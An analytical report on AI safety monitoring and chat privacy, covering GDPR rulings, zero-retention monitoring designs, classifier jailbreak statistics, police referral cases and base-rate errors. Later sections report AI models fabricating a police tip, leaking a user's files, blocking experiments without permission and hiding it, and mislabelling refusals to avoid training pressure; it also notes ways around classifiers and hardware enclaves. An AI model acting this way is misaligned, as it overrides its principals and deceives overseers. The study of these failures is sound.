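In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court considered who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the Board, which could reverse the codes, but were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify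 the people who wrote them. The Board still had to tell people in advance that it might share their comments.

On this reasoning, a flagged chat without its user ID is still personal data for Anthropic if Anthropic can restore the ID. For a contractor who sees only the text, it depends on whether the text could be used to identify someone. The novelist's message with her name and email address masked would probably still be personal data, since the contractor could find her with one search, while a bare question about concert security probably would not be.

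The trained model needs a separate assessment. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the likelihood of getting people's data out of it, through a deliberate attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. The canary test would provide some of that evidence.

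In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject this change. The change would make little difference to a chatbot company that keeps the novelist's account and her original chat, but it would help the company's contractors and research partners argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to the copies they receive.

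## Safety systems that work without staff reading the conversation

If a company can't reliably anonymise flagged chats, it could seal them instead. It would then need other examples to train its safety classifiers, and a way to notice people planning harm without staff reading what they type. OpenAI and Anthropic have built systems that do much of this, but mainly for business customers, and some would be hard to adapt to a personal account like the novelist's.

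### Training classifiers on invented conversations

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifiers. OpenAI believed it needed real traffic to train them because public datasets didn't resemble what its customers typed. The researchers therefore took examples from the company's own service. Harmful text is rare, and a random sample would have contained little of it, so they used active learning, in which an early version of the classifier selects texts that it rates as likely to be harmful or classifies with low confidence. People label those texts, the classifier trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

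Such a classifier picks roughly the texts that a strict loop would seal. Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3 write examples, including some of rare kinds of harm, but only as a supplement.

Anthropic relied much more on invented examples for *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what they should block, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then wrote many requests and answers of each kind, translated some, and reworded others to imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained one classifier to check what users type and another to check what Claude writes. They added harmless text from a contractor to the training data to reduce false alarms.

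An early version of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests. The revised version cut the share of 10,000 invented jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations, about one in 260. In a public test in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a jailbreak that worked on every question.

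A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the refusals to 0.05% of real traffic. The system screens every exchange with a low-compute check on Claude's internal activity and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. Testers spent 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness.

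So a company can train a good classifier mostly on conversations that didn't come from users. It still needs real traffic to measure false alarms, though it may not need to read any of it. Very few people ask Claude how to make nerve gas, so nearly all of those 0.05% are probably mistakes. The company can count them without reading them, but the count doesn't show what the mistakes have in common.

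These results may not apply to the concert hall case. Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where information such as a recipe for nerve gas is dangerous whoever asks for it. A question about sneaking a weapon past the guards matters only if the person means to do it. The company can invent useful examples of attackers and novelists only if it already knows how their chats differ. If the model writing the examples has learned about attackers from thrillers, the classifier may learn to flag people who write like characters in thrillers, including novelists.

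Invented examples also cover only the methods the company has thought of. Paid testers can find some others, but they probably can't find out what a real attacker's chats look like over three months.

Another option is a model that needs no training examples for the particular rule. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could do better on complex risks.

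Some of those examples could come from users who agree to provide them. When reviewers dismiss the novelist's flag, the company could tell her about the mistake and ask to train the classifier on her chat. Many people would ignore the message, and those who agreed might not be typical, but even a few thousand false alarms from real chats would help. Unlike Anthropic's exception for flagged chats, this would leave the decision to her.

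### Danger spread over several chats

A classifier can check a single request, and the provider can then discard the text. Safety checks have usually worked this way under zero data retention (ZDR), a term in some business customers' contracts under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request.

Such checks can miss a danger that appears only over several chats. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools might detect it. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher, but together they may suggest a planned cyberattack.

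Anthropic is also worried about "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's September threat report, which documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

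The man planning to attack the concert hall could spread his questions out in the same way. He might ask about bag searches on Monday and fire exits on Thursday, and a week later ask when the foyer is busiest. To connect these questions, somebody has to store them for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to store and connect questions like these without letting their staff read them.

### How Private Safety Processing works

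OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. It began introducing the system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective that also summarises OpenAI's implementation guide.

Suppose the novelist's publisher has a ZDR contract and runs a writing assistant on OpenAI's models. If she asks the assistant about the concert hall, the system works roughly as follows:

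1. OpenAI's software processes the request and runs its usual automated checks on that exchange.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the publisher's own cloud storage. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
3. The record expires after 30 days. The publisher must not set its storage to delete the record sooner.
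4. OpenAI's software analyses related exchanges together, looking for signs of misuse.
5. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of the alert and decide whether to act against the customer. The publisher gets the full alert.
6. The publisher investigates using its own records. To appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI relevant information, which may include the novelist's words.

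Because of the sampling rule, the publisher's storage may also contain chats that no classifier found suspicious.

The publisher can also hold an encryption key, so that OpenAI's key alone can't unlock the record. OpenAI describes this kind of arrangement for a related product. One key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own system encrypts that key. OpenAI needs the customer's system to decrypt the content key, so the customer can cut off access by withdrawing permission. While permission lasts, OpenAI's software can read the text even though its staff can't.

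Privacy is weakest during an appeal, because a customer that the software wrongly flags may have to show OpenAI confidential chats to prove its innocence. The publisher might also choose to reveal the novelist's plot to keep its access to the assistant, and the novelist may have no say in the decision.

OpenAI has since published the technical white paper it had promised for September, and refers customers to the appendix for details of a variant called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off". Under it, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI reserves the right to move a particular customer to Private Retention by making a model ineligible for ZDR.

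OpenAI also reserves a stronger power, Safety Retention, for when it is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". After notifying the customer in writing, OpenAI may keep chats that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. Advance notice is reasonable if the customer is honest and one of its employees is dangerous, but a customer that is itself planning a crime could respond by moving elsewhere. OpenAI's promise that its staff will not read flagged chats therefore normally holds for ZDR customers, but OpenAI can suspend it if it is worried enough about a particular customer.

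### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic at first chose to keep the text itself. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. The rule first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November it also applied to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Businesses with zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts had to accept the rule or use older models.

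Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, by default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled route, for example when automated systems have flagged it for potential harm. A tamper-proof log records each access, and the reviewers can't suppress entries. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

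This gives the novelist less privacy than OpenAI's system, because a stranger at Anthropic may read her chapters. But he can see that they are chapters of a novel, so he can clear her without asking her publisher for anything. He could also recognise a real threat and call the police. The log is much like the one Christakis wants for Sealed Mode.

At launch, Anthropic said in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it kept the text "for trust and safety purposes". It now says that it keeps the text "to support our safety work". The change may mean nothing, but "safety work" could include safety research, a loose term that Anthropic also uses in its exception for flagged consumer chats.

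Anthropic's promise about training is firmer. It announced a replacement for the rule in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and denied that it had wanted the data for training. It added that it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". A safety classifier is also a model, so the promise seems to cover classifiers, though Anthropic did not mention them there. Consumers have no equivalent promise for chats that a classifier flags.

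According to Axios, Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions.

### Anthropic's replacement for the rule

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened as a public beta in November 2026, is much closer to OpenAI's design. The stored text is in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send their findings to the customer as "Safety Cases", which contain no prompts or responses. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data stays in the provider's environment.

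Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review the conversations, and that the conversations are not used to train models or classifiers. This is the clearest ban on training in any of these systems because it explicitly covers classifiers.

However, customers have to opt in to these protections. Anthropic treats storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a business could keep the logs itself and still give Anthropic's reviewers access to them. The business also pays its cloud provider for the storage. Eligible customers can use the covered models with ordinary ZDR while Anthropic introduces the system, but Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

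Even under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules, but it has no text to check those results against.

Like any strict loop, the ban on training classifiers stops Anthropic from learning directly from the novelist's false alarm. But if the publisher's security team worked out that the Safety Case was about a thriller, it could tell Anthropic the alert was wrong. If enough customers reported false alarms about fiction, Anthropic could invent examples to fix the problem without seeing anyone's plot.

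### Looking at groups of chats

Anthropic can also find such patterns with Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each chat, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, so staff see only the groups that pass both checks.

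The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented chats whose subjects they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each prompt looked harmless on its own, but the accounts used similar prompts. Anthropic then removed the accounts' access, so someone must have been able to trace the prompts back to them.

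The researchers also compared Clio's results with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers and found groups of harmless chats that the classifiers often flagged, such as chats about combat in *Dungeons & Dragons* and chats where job seekers had pasted in their own CVs. This partly answers the objection that a sealed company can't correct its mistakes. If staff saw a large group called "plotting scenes for crime novels" with a high flag rate, they would know roughly what was wrong and could invent new training examples to fix it.

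Clio is much worse at finding a lone attacker. His questions about the concert hall may end up in the same group as the novelist's, or in a group so small that the system hides it to keep people from being identified. Clio is therefore better for finding spam networks and faulty classifiers than for finding planned attacks.

### Can outsiders check the software?

The promises about staff access depend on software that customers can't fully inspect. The model has to process a prompt to answer it, and the monitoring software has to process it too, so the text passes through the provider's computers no matter who stores it afterwards. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company's systems may have access to data that its employees can't see. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their designs, neither had explained in detail how its monitoring software would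 work or published an independent audit.

Confidential computing could provide better evidence. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected, encrypted part of memory that even the machine's operator can't normally read. It can also produce a signed fingerprint of the program, a process called remote attestation. The publisher could set its key system to unlock the novelist's chat only for a program with an approved fingerprint. If OpenAI altered the program to copy chats to its staff, the fingerprint would change and the key system would not unlock the chat.

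Apple uses a similar idea for its Private Cloud Compute servers. It publishes the software so that researchers can examine it, and iPhones send requests only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

Safety monitoring is harder to open up this way, because an attacker who had the classifier could keep rewording questions until it stopped flagging them. A company could instead let an independent auditor inspect the program in confidence and approve its fingerprint. But companies update classifiers often, and each update changes the fingerprint, so either the auditor would have to check every version or customers would have to trust the company between audits.

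Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, presents these techniques in *Improving Safety with Privacy* as a way to run safety checks without routine human access. Tetali says the remaining problems include software updates, appeals, incidents, and which parts of the system people have to trust.

The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not a dishonest data centre employee. Attestation also proves only which program ran, so an approved program that is badly designed and sends too much information to staff will still have a valid fingerprint.

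### When the alert goes to the customer

Both companies' new systems depend on business customers that have their own storage and security staff. Axios reports that OpenAI's system does not cover people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic's rule for covered models changed nothing for consumers, because the company already kept their chats.

Extending the systems to consumers would take more than OpenAI's willingness, because the alerts go to the customer. When the publisher's assistant flags the novelist, OpenAI alerts the publisher. If a man uses his own ChatGPT account to plan an attack, he is the customer, so the system that protects a business's secrets would tell him that he had been noticed and ask him to investigate his own conduct.

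An employee may not want her employer to get the alert either. Suppose she complains about her manager to the company's assistant for twelve weeks, and the system flags the chats as a possible threat. Under OpenAI's ordinary process for ChatGPT, a stranger with no stake in the dispute would read them. Under the new systems, her employer's security team would investigate, and the manager might hear about it. This is a quick way to warn the likely victim if the employee is dangerous, but if she was only venting, she might have preferred to have a stranger read the chats.

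The systems may not look for such threats. Anthropic says its monitoring looks for, among other things, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's announcement concentrates on misuse of AI systems and on agents that exceed their instructions. Neither company mentions people planning to shoot somebody, though their lists may not be complete.

If OpenAI did receive an alert about violence, its staff would see something like "violence, severe". That would be enough to suspend the publisher's access, but not to decide whether the danger was credible and imminent. Staff wouldn't know which concert hall to protect, and they might not know who had typed the question, since the publisher may be the only one that knows who its users are. They would have to ask the publisher for the chat or rely on it to call the police. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible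 for complying with any legal duty to report, but a company with no such duty might choose not to report, to avoid the publicity.

Images of child sexual abuse are the exception. If a classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for staff to examine, even for customers with ZDR or Private Retention, because American law requires it to report such material. The companies could in principle make a similar exception for imminent threats to life, but it would have to cover text, which is much harder to judge than an image. The novelist's chapters, for example, might trigger it by mistake.

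It is also unclear whether a court in a case against the AI company could obtain the new 30-day records in a customer's storage. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. The order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had none of their text.

### Which version of the loop each design achieves

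The table assumes that the companies keep their promises. For Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it also assumes that the customer has chosen all three protections.

| Design | Who can read a flagged chat? | Can the company train on it? | Closest version of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | The customer | Only if the customer agrees | Strict |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No | Strict |
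| Anthropic's 30-day rule | The customer and approved Anthropic reviewers | Only with permission | Strict, or safety-only if "safety work" includes building classifiers |
| Clio | Staff normally see only descriptions of groups | Clio sets no rule | Anonymised reuse, for the descriptions only |

Training on invented conversations doesn't create a loop by itself, but it means the company loses less by giving up the real chats to keep a strict one.

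Anthropic's 30-day rule would be the easiest of these to adapt for consumers, although businesses disliked it most. It works for users without cloud storage or a security team, and the company can still call the police. Anthropic already has the storage and the reviewers. For the novelist's personal account, it could adopt the restricted group of reviewers and the tamper-proof log, and stop training on flagged chats without permission. A reviewer might still read her chapters, and the company would have to rely more on invented examples, willing users and group statistics to correct the classifier that flagged her.

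## Cases in which a user was reported, or was not

The best reason to let a company's staff read flagged chats is that doing so might prevent a killing. In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees read one user's conversations about gun violence, and some wanted to call the Canadian police. OpenAI's leadership decided against it, and eight months later the user killed eight people.

### Tumbler Ridge

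OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, says some staff who read the chats saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". OpenAI's leaders concluded that the chats did not meet the company's "higher threshold" for a credible and imminent threat. The company banned the account, kept the chats and did not tell the police.

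On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found that account only after her name became public. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a company knowing less about a dangerous user than it did before the ban.

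On 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for AI that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today, under the more flexible criteria it had since adopted. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds for its automated systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April. Neither letter mentions that employees had recommended reporting the account and been overruled.

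O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", so the looser criteria were probably in place before the shooting, while OpenAI still had the conversations. If it had rechecked the accounts it had recently banned, it might have found this one in time. Any company that loosens its criteria could recheck past cases, but only if it has kept the chats.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have found a reason to act, or the teenager might have told them she was writing a story. According to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera article, American authorities charged a man in Washington State on 14 October with conspiring with Van Rootselaar to plan the attack. If the charge is true, some of the evidence lay outside ChatGPT. An investigation in 2025 might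 have uncovered it, or might have taken place before there was a plot.

Most of what ChatGPT told her is not public. A lawsuit filed in British Columbia in March, on behalf of a 12-year-old who survived with severe brain injuries, alleges that ChatGPT gave "information, guidance, and assistance to plan a mass casualty event". Al Jazeera cites reports that ChatGPT discussed how well a particular shotgun would work in a crowded classroom. If these accounts are right, ChatGPT answered at least some of her dangerous questions instead of refusing them.

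Most of the other lawsuits are in California. Chiang (2026) reported on 2 September, in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, that school staff and students were filing 30 suits there, in addition to seven by victims' families. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. OpenAI then filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits, Weichel (2026) reported on 18 September in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Three days later the province announced its own suit in California, which accuses OpenAI of failing to prevent the attack despite knowing about the conversations (Mall (2026), in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The litigation was still under way in mid-October, and the plaintiffs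 have yet to prove their claims.

These suits give every AI company a reason to report more users. Companies face much less pressure to report fewer, because someone who is wrongly reported may never find out, and will usually have suffered less than a family in Tumbler Ridge. The Next Web mentions another suit, which accuses OpenAI of ignoring three warnings about a dangerous user, including an internal flag for mass casualties.

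### San Francisco

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* relays what *The San Francisco Standard* learned from the police report. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. The police had not arrested or charged him when the newspaper published its story on 4 September.

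A spokesperson for Anthropic said this was the safeguards process "working as intended". The company had good reason to take the message seriously. Days later, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. A joke about owning a rifle and wanting to shoot a named person is also hard to recognise as a joke from the text alone.

The delay of more than three days between the message and the call is harder to explain. Anthropic's policy allows it to volunteer a user's information when it believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. Such a delay is slow for an imminent danger, and if the call could wait until after the weekend, it is less clear that the exception applied. The reviewers may not have seen the message until Monday, in which case Anthropic needs more people working at weekends.

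The American Prospect, which is sharply critical of Anthropic, cites a report in the *Standard* that the company refused to show officers the messages because of an internal policy. Such a policy has some merit, since it keeps most of a chat private and the police can still ask a court for the rest. But the man had already lost the privacy that mattered most, because the police knew his name and what he had allegedly said. Withholding the text made it harder for them to decide whether he was joking. If the emergency justified naming him, it presumably also justified showing them the few messages that had caused the alarm.

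Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own chief executive. Its reviewers work for the man they were protecting, so an outside reviewer would be especially useful in a case like this. Anthropic may still have judged correctly, and most companies would call the police if somebody threatened their staff.

### Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and, because they were so severe, passed them to human reviewers, who reported them. Anthropic has not confirmed this account.

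Deputies detained her at home without incident. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude like a "diary". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, published on 1 December, reports the arrest and the charge but no verdict or dismissal.

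Her explanation may matter in court. Florida's law on written threats covers those sent in a way that lets another person see them. Writing in a diary wouldn't normally count as sending a threat, but Anthropic's staff could read this one. The prosecution may therefore depend on the same staff access that led to her arrest. If Anthropic's system had prevented employees from reading what she wrote, it would have been harder to argue that she had sent the threat to anyone.

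The arrest shows that the deputies took the messages as seriously as Anthropic's reviewers had, though it doesn't establish that she would have attacked. A message about a new gun, a day after a threat to shoot people, is about as clear a warning as a company is likely to get. If the reviewers had ignored it and she had then gone to the sheriff's office, they would have had a hard time defending themselves.

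However, the referral exposed far more of her private life than Anthropic alone could have. News outlets obtained the arrest report, printed her name and quoted what she had typed. In San Francisco, a newspaper similarly obtained the police report and tracked down the user. A company can promise to use a flagged chat only to handle the danger, but it can't hold the police, the courts or the press to that promise. The promise therefore protects a user much less once the company has reported her, even if she turns out to be harmless.

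### How cases become public

OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in the same quarter as both of Anthropic's. The referrals that reach the news are probably not typical. Journalists hear about a case when somebody dies, the police make an arrest, or a reporter obtains a document about a famous target. If officers visited the novelist, looked at her manuscript and left, she might well prefer not to tell anyone.

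Successful referrals are hard to recognise too. Suppose the police visit a man who has written about attacking a concert, and no attack follows. He may have given up his plan because of the visit, or he may never have planned an attack. The company and the police would see the same result either way, so even a complete list of referrals would not show how many attacks the referrals had prevented.

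The cases are still useful as examples of what can go wrong. At Tumbler Ridge, a company did not report a user who then killed people. In San Francisco, a company gave the police the name of a man who, if he is telling the truth, had made a bad joke. Any policy on referrals risks both mistakes, and anecdotes can't establish how common each one is.

Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. Human reviewers can ask for more context, but in the Tumbler Ridge case they had it and still disagreed with their managers about what it meant.

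### Were these chats used for training or advertising?

There is no public evidence that either company used the chats in these cases for general training or advertising. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention either subject, and the press accounts are about whether the company should have called the police.

The requests in these cases were probably not used for advertising. ChatGPT had no advertisements when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account. OpenAI began testing them the day before the shooting, and only in the United States. Claude has no outside advertising.

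It is less certain whether the messages from San Francisco and Florida were used for training. Anthropic could have trained some models on them under its exception for flagged chats, or it could have decided not to use evidence in a criminal case.

OpenAI must have learned something from the Tumbler Ridge chats, whether or not it trained a model on them. O'Leary said that the new criteria would cover the account, which OpenAI could know only by comparing the two. O'Leary also promised to strengthen the criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy". Read literally, a strict loop would forbid using the chats this way, since the danger in them had passed. It is hard to believe anybody would want such a rule after a school shooting. The case is a good argument for a safety-only loop, with "safety" defined to include correcting the reviewers' criteria as well as the software.

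It also supports keeping flagged chats for a fixed period, because the police and the plaintiffs can both use conversations that were eight months old at the time of the shooting.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In all of these cases, people decided whether to call the police. On 18 July 2026, an AI model contacted the police by itself, and what it told them was false.

In an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted at 11:27 p.m.: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model also named the street and asked the police to get in touch.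 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe the killer, so the model had invented both the sighting and the match.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

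Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw or got around a restriction on data. It judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House because some involved government websites, and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

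The tip has little in common with the Florida arrest, though the two are sometimes mentioned together. In Philadelphia, no user was under suspicion and no classifier had flagged a chat. The model had to invent a task for a page with a form on it, and filling in the form was the obvious choice, so it was probably not trying to solve a murder. The case still shows how easily a model with web access can send the police a plausible but false tip. If the spam filter had not stopped this one, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

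### Tests of models that act against their users

A model can contact the authorities only if somebody gives it a tool such as email or a web browser, as companies increasingly do when they use models as agents. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the police or journalists in tests where it found serious wrongdoing, had command-line access, and was told to take initiative. O'Reilly's opinion piece *whistle blowing models* warned that models which report people would produce many false positives and endanger people who were merely curious.

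In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in invented situations. In one, a model works on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. He asks it to tell investors that they will share $180,000. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000, and that the company's lawyer told him not to send any figure until she approved it.

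OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes helped Marcus hide the payment. In one run, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud and passed details from his files to the lawyer. Marcus told it to stop, but while he was away it wrote to the investors, warning them not to rely on the notice. It contacted the likely victims rather than the police, but it still shared his private information without his consent.

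The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model, and a second model scored the results. The scores measure how often a model tampered with the company's records, so they do not give a rate for reporting. GPT-5.5 tampered in 13 of its 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

Another scenario comes closer to measuring how often models act without permission. In it, the model works for an AI company that is about to run an experiment the model has objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in seven, but both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models, so these figures don't predict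 how often models will act this way in ordinary use.

Removing a model's access to email would not entirely solve the problem, because the model could persuade a person to send the message. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Claude found that a new model seemed to have failed a safety check. When a simulated Amodei told it to drop the matter, Claude kept raising concerns and helped an employee blow the whistle.

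### Why a person should make the referral

OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing as an example. Under these rules, the model should refuse if a user asks for help with a crime. Lynch and colleagues read Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly.

Tumbler Ridge could be used to argue that models should report threats directly, since a model that did so would not have had to persuade OpenAI's leadership. But it would also have reported people whom the staff would have cleared, because it would have decided with less information. A reviewer can look at the account's history, consult an expert and wait for a colleague's opinion. An agent on Marcus's laptop sees only the files there, and it can't take back an email if it has misunderstood them.

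The police are also better off with a call from a company, because they know who is calling, can ask for more evidence, and can complain if the information was wrong. The Philadelphia police could not question their supposed witness. A better remedy for what happened at OpenAI would be to let trained reviewers refer cases to the police without the executives' approval, or at least to have an outside auditor look at every case in which managers overrule them.

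Even when a person makes the final decision, the model still has influence, because in most cases the person sees only what an automated system has flagged. Lynch and colleagues tested whether models label conversations honestly when they dislike the consequences. They gave other models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked whether it had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no.

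Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when the prompt warned that a "no" would be used to train future models not to make such refusals. It was wrong 27.8% of the time without the warning, and 16.7% of the time when the prompt said that a "yes" would have that effect instead. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time even with the warning, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about, so other models might do worse on other subjects.

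The experiment was about training labels, not threats of violence. But OpenAI uses reasoning models to help decide which chats its staff should see, and a model might decline to flag a user if it predicted that the police would treat her unfairly. A company could reduce this risk by not telling the model what happens after a flag, though the model might infer it. To check whether the model was withholding chats, staff would have to read a sample of those it had marked harmless, almost all of which would belong to users who had given no cause for review.

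## How often alerts are wrong

Very few people who use a chatbot are planning to kill anyone, so a detector that rarely misjudges a user can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

### The base-rate calculation

Three numbers determine what share of flags are right:

- the base rate b, the share of users who are really planning an attack
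- the sensitivity s, the share of those planners whom the detector flags
- the specificity c, the share of everyone else whom it leaves alone

Among N users there are bN planners, and the detector flags s × bN of them. It also flags (1 − c) × (1 − b)N of the other users. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, and cancelling N, gives:

share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

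In an invented example, a chatbot has one billion users, and one in a million, or 1,000 people, are planning an attack. Over a year, a detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and about one million other people, so only about one in 1,100 flagged people is planning an attack.

Staff then review every flag, upholding 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. If the detector flags the novelist, there is a 99% chance that the reviewers will clear her. The company still reports about 10,000 harmless people to the police along with 720 planners, so roughly 7% of its referrals are right.

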